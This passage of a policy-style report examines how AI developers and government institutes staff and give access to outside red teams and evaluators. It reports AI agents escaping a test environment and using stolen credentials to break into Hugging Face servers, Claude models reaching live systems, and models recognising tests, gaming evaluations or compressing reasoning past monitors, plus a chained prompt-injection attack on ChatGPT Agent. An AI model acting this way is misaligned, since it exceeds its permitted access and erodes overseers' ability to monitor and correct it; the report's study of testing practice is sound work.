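Ahmad and colleagues list six limits of outside red teaming. Findings go out of date as a model changes. Reading harmful material can distress testers, and early access can give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business. The other three limits, which matter especially for a team drawn from many fields, are cost, dangerous information and the knowledge that testers need.

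Campaigns take a lot of money and staff time, so OpenAI wants to convert findings into automated tests. Automation is better suited to checking known problems than to discovering new ones. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that automated attackers had typically repeated known strategies or produced new ones that failed, and introduces a training method that rewards an attacking model for variety. Such a method can vary the route to a harm, but OpenAI's version still starts from a list of goals that another model writes, such as obtaining instructions for building a bomb.

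Keeping dangerous findings secret makes it harder for specialists to work together. If a tester finds a way to extract weapons advice, the company has to limit who learns of it, because a leak would help attackers. But the same restriction can keep a security tester from learning that a biosecurity specialist has found half of a hazard. In the detection model from the theory section, secrecy lowers c, the probability that two specialists connect what they noticed. One answer is to clear a few people to read findings from every field. This costs less than clearing everyone, and it is safer than clearing nobody because someone can still connect the findings.

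As models improve, testers need more expertise to judge their answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. At the lower one, a model could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the higher one, it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop new weapons. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic judges that the model has reached the lower threshold but not the higher, and acknowledges some uncertainty. Many trained biologists could help check the first judgement, but checking the second requires people with that rare talent, and every company that wants to make this check will be competing for them.

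### Four routes compared

A developer can employ a specialist, contract one for a few hours, pay a specialist firm or work with a government institute. In its job notice *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) experience and offers between $158,400 and $320,000 a year plus shares. The specialist will shape test questions, look for outside experts, judge the quality of their reports, and make the final biological assessment before OpenAI pays a "bio bounty", a reward to an outsider who finds a serious weakness.

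That makes the specialist well placed to connect the company's knowledge with that of outsiders. It also means that one person's blind spots could affect the questions, the choice of experts and the judgement of their reports. OpenAI wants this person to lead work on the findings with its policy, legal and safety teams. However, the notice mentions no power to delay a release, so the post does not make its holder a hazard owner.

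A job notice is evidence of what a company wanted at the time. It cannot prove that the company filled the job, that colleagues followed the new hire's advice, or that the company lacks expertise it isn't advertising for.

Contracting individual specialists costs less per person and covers more fields. OpenAI pays members of its network for the time they spend on projects but doesn't state the rate. If it paid $200 an hour, the top salary in the job notice would cover ten hours of work from each of 160 people. That could include several people from each of the network's 26 fields, though ten hours would be too short for any of them to learn how the company works.

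Specialist firms usually use their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says OpenAI has given such firms early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, access to the chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). All the firms may accept payment or computing credits, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. But the firms sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Its sample contract treats the output of an unreleased model as confidential, including anything the tester creates with it.

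OpenAI says that its review protects secrets and catches factual errors, and it would share almost none of the material without a promise of such review. Several firms have published critical work under these terms. But outsiders can read only the reports that passed the review, so they cannot tell whether the terms ever kept an important finding from the public.

The following comparison is a judgement based on these terms and on the cases below.

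| Route | Access | Independence | Speed | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Widest, including colleagues and unfinished models | Low, since the company can dismiss the person | Slow to hire, then available throughout development | A full salary |
| Individual contractor | A test version, usually through a chat window or a programming interface | Moderate, since the person has another career but signs a confidentiality agreement | Fast for someone already on a list | Hours worked |
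| Specialist firm | Often early versions, sometimes without safeguards | Moderate, since the firm has its own methods but needs continued access | Depends on negotiating terms | Fees or computing credits, unless the firm declines them |
| Government partner | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | High, since its funding comes from elsewhere | Depends on when the developer hands over the model | Mainly staff time |

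### Matching the route to the field

Biosecurity suits a mix of employees and contractors. A virologist can learn a good deal by questioning a model, without seeing how it works inside. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, and asked them to try their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The experts rated how much the model would help someone like themselves and estimated, without observing any novices, how much it would help a novice. An employee with the right clearance can safeguard the dangerous details between testing campaigns.

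Offensive cybersecurity is the easiest of the four fields to contract out, because a tester can often check a result by running the attack. Irregular, a firm that specialises in such tests, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model succeeded in every simulated network attack, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for Sol. The two models scored almost the same at evading detection, with 52% and 51%. A test on which one model scores 100% cannot measure improvement in the next, so the developer has to go back to specialists for harder tests.

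Contracting also divides work between two organisations, and hazards can be missed where their responsibilities meet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. In three incidents, Claude models had reached the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test systems connected to the internet. Both organisations had people able to check a network connection, so the failure resembles the broken signal at the steelworks, which each department expected the other to repair.

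Even expert, independent government testers can be unable to check an important safeguard. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that its own outside red teaming had confirmed that the safeguards worked, and the public had to rely on the company's word.

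Interpretability is much harder to contract out. To find out whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, a researcher might give it thousands of prompts of both kinds, record the numbers it computes internally, and look for a pattern that separates the two. Suppressing that pattern would show whether the model's behaviour depends on it. A chat window doesn't show these numbers, so the researcher needs either a copy of the model's weights or control of a company computer that runs the model.

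Model weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a company can answer a virologist's questions for months without exposing them. Ahmad and colleagues therefore leave interpretability out of their scheme for giving red teamers access, noting that it may require deeper access. Outsiders can practise on models with public weights, but their findings about one model may not apply to another.

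Equipment is another obstacle. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations other than the major AI companies have the computers and skills to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review it over several weeks instead. Their advice changed the final procedure. Outside assessors can also review interpretability work without repeating it, but they have to trust that the company recorded its measurements correctly.

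Alternatively, a developer can bring outside researchers into the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for Goodfire, an interpretability company, to place researchers at OpenAI, where they will examine the internal workings of its models during training. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like ordinary contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. So an outside specialist in this field works almost as an employee does, and could become one through an acquisition.

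Reading a model's chain of thought can partly substitute for studying its internal computations and needs no access to weights, but it may be getting less useful. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, reports that the model's reasoning is shorter and more compressed than its predecessor's, which leaves less for a monitor to read. If that trend continues, companies will need more people who can study internal computations directly.

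Companies can also contract social scientists and clinicians to work through a chat window, where they can judge within a few hours whether an answer is insulting, misleading or medically unsafe. Observing loneliness or dependence develop over several months would require follow-up studies or records of real conversations. Companies hold those records but have to protect users' privacy, so social science has an access problem similar to that of interpretability, although a special computer would not solve it. OpenAI consults some of these specialists through advisory bodies, including a network of physicians and a council on well-being. An adviser may see a problem that a tester would miss, but only if staff present the relevant material.

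### Which outside testers examined what

Developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability on a simulated network. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, appears in both companies' records. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card for its November 2026 models, lists a METR report on their capabilities. The table shows these and other outside tests of recent models.

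| Domain | Outside organisation | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | SecureBio, through its test of virology skills | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| Long tasks without human help | METR | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| Automated AI research | METR | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| General capabilities | METR | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Mowshowitz |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Irregular |
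| Offensive cybersecurity | UK AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| Actions beyond the permitted task | UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra | Futurum Group |
| Falsified data | Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | GPT-6 Astra | Futurum Group |

Half of these tests concern computer security or the model's own conduct, and none concerns the model's effects on its users. That may partly reflect who has founded testing organisations. Within weeks, a developer can hire a firm that specialises in hacking tests, but it might struggle to find one that specialises in how chatbots affect teenagers. Companies also consult individual experts, who would not appear in a list of organisations, so a field missing from the table may still have been examined.

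Readers can learn little about how thorough a test was from the tester's name. In a survey response reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, the firm Pattern Labs and two government institutes as partners that had added a layer of checking for key risks, but it did not specify which partner checked which risk. MindStudio, a software company, writes on its blog that Apollo had only about three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Three days might be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but would leave little time to investigate anything unexpected.

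What a tester can learn also depends on which version they saw. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A tester who saw only Fable might measure its refusals but learn little about what the model could do without them. Testing only Mythos would reveal more about those capabilities but little about Fable's refusals.

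Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a statement that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. A list of outside testers, however distinguished, does not show that the testing was complete.

### The dispute over contact with METR

Outside testers depend on employees to tell them what to ask for and where to look. In October 2026, a public dispute arose over how one employee had done this.

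*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical point of contact.

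Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak says the company told him orally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three deny any foul play in their dealings with METR. In a joint letter, they wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use them to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

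OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR. Wang gives a different reason for her own dismissal, involving access to an executive's email, so the three cases may not have had a single cause.

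OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, and Korbak has no written statement of the reason he gives for losing his job. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether he broke a reasonable rule or was dismissed for being candid with an auditor. Either way, the employee who connects a company with its outside testers has the difficult task of telling them enough to recognize hazards without breaching the employer's rules. A company can make this easier by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what its contact may share and who will decide unclear cases.

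### Outside assessors inside the company

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident emerged, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out the case for this. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, by which time a dangerous model might already have done harm inside the company. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

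In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. OpenAI had not ended its work with METR, although the dismissed researchers had feared it might. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months, which is far more than a few days of work before a launch.

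Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. For six weeks, Transluce staff will have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to raw chains of thought, records of past training and testing, and safety-case documents. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

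NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. But if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule restricts the kind of conversation that might reveal a boundary hazard.

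OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who was lead author on the 2024 red-teaming paper, says the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since the assessors will see far more than an ordinary red teamer does but far less than Altman's promise suggested.

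The agreements also reduce the circularity in one place. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in a training run OpenAI has chosen, the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. All four groups, however, will study alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models behave as intended and whether anyone would notice if they did not. OpenAI has given its deepest outside access to specialists in machine learning, while the virologists and psychologists on its lists may still work only a few hours a year through a test window.

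## Public records: how safety institutes staff themselves and what rules ask of evaluation teams

Government institutes can offer full-time jobs to the kinds of specialists that companies often hire by the hour. They advertise these jobs publicly, so outsiders can see which fields they want to combine. European and American officials have also published advice on who should be on a team that evaluates AI models. Like OpenAI's job notices, these records are evidence of intentions, but they don't prove that anyone followed the advice.

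### Teams at the UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched its institute in 2023 and shifted its remit towards security in 2025. The institute's chemical and biological team, Chem-Bio, has the widest mix of specialists. The AI Security Institute's job notice *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which has a September 2026 deadline, lists the team's members as machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, policy specialists and generalists.

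The new researcher will study specialised biological models, which predict the structure of molecules or design new ones. A design that looks good on a computer may fail in the laboratory, so the researcher has to compare the models' output with published experiments, expert opinion and sometimes new experiments by outside partners. Candidates need experience with such models, strong machine-learning skills and enough biology to judge whether a result makes sense. Deep knowledge of a field such as virology is an advantage but not required.

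The institute therefore wants someone who can work in two fields, alongside colleagues who know one of them better. In the theory section's detection model, one such person did slightly better than six specialists who communicated poorly, and the institute seems to expect a similar benefit. It also interviews candidates about communication and team dynamics, which affect whether colleagues connect what they notice.

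A second post, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, deals with coordination. The manager's job is to turn researchers' vague questions into plans, manage technical work with the defence ministry, its science laboratory Dstl and the UK Health Security Agency, and make sure that "nothing falls through the cracks". However, the post covers only one team, and the manager is supposed to influence researchers through competence rather than authority. The manager can recommend starting or stopping work, but a hazard owner would also need the power to decide.

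Three other teams cover computer intrusion, the reliability of tests and effects on users.

| Team | What it studies | Expertise the institute mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Chem-Bio | Whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and whether safeguards would prevent it | Machine learning, chemistry, biology, biosecurity, behavioural science and policy |
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | Hacking, long tasks without human help, and automated AI research | Cybersecurity and software engineering |
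| Model Transparency | Whether tests and monitoring still work when models recognise a test or conceal their reasoning | Interpretability, model evaluation and research on large language models |
| Human Influence | How AI changes people's attitudes and behaviour, including through persuasion, flattery and emotional attachment | Behavioural, cognitive and computational social science, and machine learning |

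The AI Security Institute's cyber team builds simulated networks for models to attack and tests new models before release, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. The cyber team also checks reports of unusual behaviour, such as models cheating in tests. This overlaps with the work of the Model Transparency team, which studies how models game their evaluations. The two teams have to agree on who will examine a suspicious result, or each might leave it to the other, as the testers of the Milstar rocket did with the flight tape.

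The AI Security Institute's Human Influence team can study dependence on chatbots without access to the private chats companies hold, because the institute runs its own randomised trials and has followed people over time to learn how humanlike AI encourages them to form relationships with it. Study volunteers may still differ from people who turn to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The team lists methods from the social and computer sciences rather than clinical medicine, so it may need to borrow a psychiatrist to recognise the early signs of such a crisis.

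### How pay, vetting and residence rules narrow the pool

Most of the institute's offers for these technical posts fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. In the biological-models notice, the top salary is £74,605 in base pay plus a technical allowance of £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97% of base pay into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top salary.

At $1.30 to the pound, the institute's top salary is about $189,000, towards the lower end of the range in OpenAI's notice for a biosafety specialist. The jobs differ somewhat, and a government post offers a generous pension and access to several companies' unreleased models. But a specialist who qualifies for both would usually give up a lot of money by choosing the institute.

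The institute justifies the allowance by the need for deep expertise in AI safety and advanced AI systems. That reason fits a machine-learning researcher who could otherwise work for OpenAI, but it is less clear how the institute would pay an experienced virologist or psychiatrist who knows little about AI. The biological-models post also requires at least nine working days in every ten, with three days a week in the London office. A university virologist with a laboratory to run, or a doctor with patients, could hardly accept it without giving up the work that keeps their knowledge current.

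Security vetting excludes more people. Chem-Bio researchers need SC clearance, the usual check for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV), a more intrusive check for the most sensitive work. The AI Security Institute sponsors candidates through both but may dismiss anyone who later loses clearance. Its published residence rules are inconsistent. The table compares the researcher notice with the institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* and its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

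| Clearance | Researcher notice | Expression of interest | Careers page |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | Normally the past 5 years in the UK | No figure | Usually 2 years or more |
| DV | Around 10 years | At least 5 of the last 10 years, including 12 months in a row | Usually 10 years or more |

A virologist who moved to London six years ago meets the DV rule in the second column but probably fails the other two. If they read the wrong page, they might well decide not to apply.

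In a small field, a few reasonable conditions can leave very few candidates. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400 people in the world could do the job and 40 of them live in Britain. If half of the 40 meet a ten-year residence rule, and one in four of those would accept the pay and hours, the institute has five possible recruits. If 30 of the 40 meet the shorter residence rule and the same share would accept, it has seven or eight.

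The restrictions vary between posts. The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor visas, but it has reserved some engineering posts in Chem-Bio for British citizens. Its notice for a six-month research post in Human Influence doesn't restrict nationality. Differences in clearance could also stop teams from sharing findings. If a behavioural scientist without DV clearance can't read a Chem-Bio finding, they can't point out that frightened people would probably act on it. As at a company, clearing a few people to read every team's findings would help.

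### Two joint tests of OpenAI's products

In 2025, British and American institutes tested OpenAI's products with teams drawn from more than one field. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf.

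CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought other protections in the product would stop an attacker from using them. They then combined the flaws, which were of a kind familiar to any software security tester, with a technique for misleading the AI model. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

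This is an example of a boundary hazard that looked harmless from one side. A conventional security team might have recorded the flaws as unusable, and a machine-learning team might never have found them. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes the group as combining both kinds of expertise.

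OpenAI credits the team's multidisciplinary approach for the discovery, but nobody gave the same product to a team made up only of security specialists. Such a team might also have found the attack, perhaps more slowly. OpenAI also chose to publicise a success, and we don't know how many mixed teams found nothing.

The British test lasted longer. Starting in May 2025, biosecurity experts and people skilled at attacking AI models worked together at the UK institute to find ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with fewer restrictions, and its internal guidance on what counted as misuse. The two organisations met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its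 filters.

The attackers knew how to get past a filter, and the biosecurity experts could judge whether what came out was dangerous. Together they covered the boundary, described in the theory section, between a team that lists forbidden topics and a team that defeats refusals. Access also helped. OpenAI showed the testers the reasoning its monitoring system produced and switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Without a comparison group, we can't separate the effect of mixing specialists from the effect of months of work and unusually good access.

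### The American centre in 2026

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which NIST updated on 30 September 2026, describes six small teams:

- Agent Security;
- Applied Systems;
- Chem/Bio;
- Cyber;
- Frontier Assessment;
- Partnerships.

None of them was hiring. Staff must be American citizens and generally work in person in Washington or San Francisco. As recently as March, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that the centre was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there.

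Of the six teams, Applied Systems is the most similar to the British Human Influence team. It studies how people use AI in real settings, but NIST's examples are user preferences and productivity gains. A psychologist interested in emotional dependence would have no obvious place on any of them.

The American centre is much smaller than its British counterpart. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's staff at more than three times the American centre's and its funding at almost six times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The estimates differ largely because Transformer counted about $15 million for the year, including part of a loan, while the Associated Press counted only the $10 million annual allocation. Both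 imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

Leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while supporters hope the change will bring more influence and money. Because the centre's teams are small, losing even three experienced people could leave a field without anyone senior enough to connect it with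 the others.

The centre partly makes up for its size by borrowing specialists. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group of experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. According to NIST (2026), evaluators from across government may join the centre's tests and regularly give feedback, and agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

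An interagency group can reach nuclear scientists and intelligence analysts whom a small centre could never hire. But its members still work for agencies with their own priorities, and those agencies may classify what they know. Two of these specialists may have no common manager below the president, which, by Faverge's reasoning about management levels, makes it hard for them to work together.

Outsiders can no longer judge the results well, because in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published record for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. That could reflect the difference in staff, what the centre tested, or what it allowed developers to publish.

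### What the EU Code asks of evaluation teams

The European Union gives more detailed instructions on who should evaluate a model. Its AI Act requires companies to assess the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models, meaning risks large enough to affect the European market or society as a whole. A Code of Practice, released by the European Commission in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, and the Commission says its safety and security chapter applies to only a few developers.

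The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, commits signatories to evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk under study. The stated aim is a "holistic and multi-disciplinary understanding". The authors give three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
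- a record of designing a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The third option would let a company count an experienced nurse or network defender who has never published a paper. Under the Code, teams should also have access, where appropriate, to a model's internal computations and a version with minimal safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, including time to design them and analyse the results. By comparison, Apollo Research reportedly had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

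With two exceptions, the Code requires a signatory to bring in independent external evaluators for each systemic risk, in addition to its own team. These evaluators need significant expertise in that risk, skill in testing models and good information security.

Under the Code, a company may go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones. It must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how large that allowance should be.

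Without this exception, a shortage of specialists could block a release indefinitely, or push companies to appoint unqualified people to meet the rule. But the company writes the call and could deter applicants with low pay or severe confidentiality terms. The exception is most likely to apply in fields with few established testing firms, where a company's own staff may also have the least experience. A regulator could ask to see the call, the applications and the reasons for each rejection.

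The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model with respect to a particular risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur. A model released before the Code can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company that overlooked a boundary hazard in the old model may therefore skip the outside evaluation that could have found it in the new one.

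### European procurement and the American framework

The European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, needs specialists of its own to check what companies report. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in six lots. Four matched the risks that every signatory of the Code must examine: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. One covered wider social risks, and one was for software to test AI agents.

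Dividing the work this way lets a small biosecurity group compete without employing hackers, and it makes each contractor's responsibility clear. It also splits the findings between contracts. A consortium that wins two lots might compare its findings, but separate winners have no particular reason to do so unless the AI Office asks them and pays for their time.

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Commission planned to have up to 60 members. The panel can alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk at European level. Under the Code, companies must consider relevant information from the panel when they compile their own lists of risks. One member who recognised a boundary hazard could therefore bring it to every signatory's attention.

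Whether the panel has such members depends on whom the Commission recruits, and Article 68 of the Act requires it to choose people for their scientific or technical expertise in AI. That might exclude an excellent psychiatrist with no record in AI, though a virologist who evaluates language models would easily qualify. The Act also requires panel members to be independent of AI developers. This is sensible, but it rules out many people who have tested unreleased models while working for a developer.

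American guidance is broader and less demanding. NIST published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. It recommends that people from different disciplines and backgrounds inform decisions about risk throughout a system's life. Under the framework, organisations should also use a range of expertise when they work out what a system is for and whom it might affect, record who took part, and prioritise opportunities to collaborate across disciplines.

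That last recommendation is closer to a call for specialists to work together than the Code's list of qualifications is. But an organisation could satisfy the request for a record with an attendance list, which would show that a security engineer and a doctor attended the same meeting but not whether they discussed the same problem.

### Competence within fields and coverage between them

None of these rules requires a check on whether a team has covered the areas between fields. The Code does require each team to combine knowledge of a risk with skill in evaluating models, so it pairs machine learning with each of biosecurity, cybersecurity and the study of manipulation. It does not require anyone to combine any two of the last three.

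A company could appoint well-qualified biological and cyber teams, hire outside evaluators for both risks, give everyone 20 days, and still miss the smokescreen attack on the outbreak monitor. The biological team might test whether the model helps to make a pathogen, and the cyber team whether it helps to break into a network. Both could do excellent work without asking whether someone might break into a health agency's data to hide a biological attack.

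Other parts of the Code could catch the problem. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to consider whether one risk can trigger others, include open-ended testing and judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. They also require a description of how each company assigns responsibility for managing systemic risk. A thorough company could use these provisions to bring its biological and cyber specialists together. A less thorough one could add up its separate risk estimates and miss any hazard that no team had listed.

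The American chemical rule requires an engineer and an operator to work on one team and examine the same equipment. The Code organizes teams by risk, so two teams can study the same AI model without discussing it with each other. No team could study every use of a general-purpose model, but a developer could choose a few important ones, such as disease monitoring or medical advice, and have specialists from every field examine each one together.

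Regulators could also ask for a record of which pairs of risks a company's specialists compared, which pairs they skipped and why, and who has authority over anything they found. Companies might fill this in mechanically, and checking a doctorate is much easier than checking whether two people understood each other. A practical test would be harder to fake. An examiner could take a weakness that has already been fixed, like the one in ChatGPT Agent, describe one half to a security specialist and the other to a machine-learning specialist, and see whether their team connects them.

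## Published remits and frameworks: which hazards they leave without an owner

A team can include the right specialists and still ignore a hazard because everyone thinks it is somebody else's job. Companies and institutes describe those jobs in public documents, so anyone can check which hazards the documents assign to nobody. Staff may work on hazards that no public document mentions, so the documents are a better guide to what an organisation has promised, and who would be accountable if a hazard went unexamined, than to what its staff do.

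### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI used 65 criteria to compare the twelve resulting frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it left the subject out, 50% if it gave decent information with important gaps, and 100% if the researchers could find nothing to improve. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

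Risk identification made up a quarter of the total score. To do well on it, a company had to cover the known risks and justify any it left out, commit to searching for unknown risks, and work out how each risk could lead to harm.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
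| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% |

Most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk. Google DeepMind was the only one to cover all four that the researchers looked for: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Yet it scored 43% for coverage of known risks, while OpenAI scored 63%. OpenAI scored higher because it divided the risk of autonomous behaviour into parts, such as sandbagging and self-replication. A company can therefore get the highest coverage score while omitting an entire kind of risk, if it describes the others in enough detail.

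Few companies explain what they leave out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rejects radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication on the grounds that the research on them is immature and often lacks clear threat models. That may be fair, but if companies wait for mature research before they look at a hazard, and the research needs access to their models, the hazard could go unexamined for a long time.

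No company scored above 10% for a commitment to search for unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal some, and NVIDIA may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a search designed for the purpose. No company commits to using red teamers' findings to update its account of how harm could happen. OpenAI's description of its red teaming includes two unexpected discoveries, so some of this work evidently happens without a commitment to do it.

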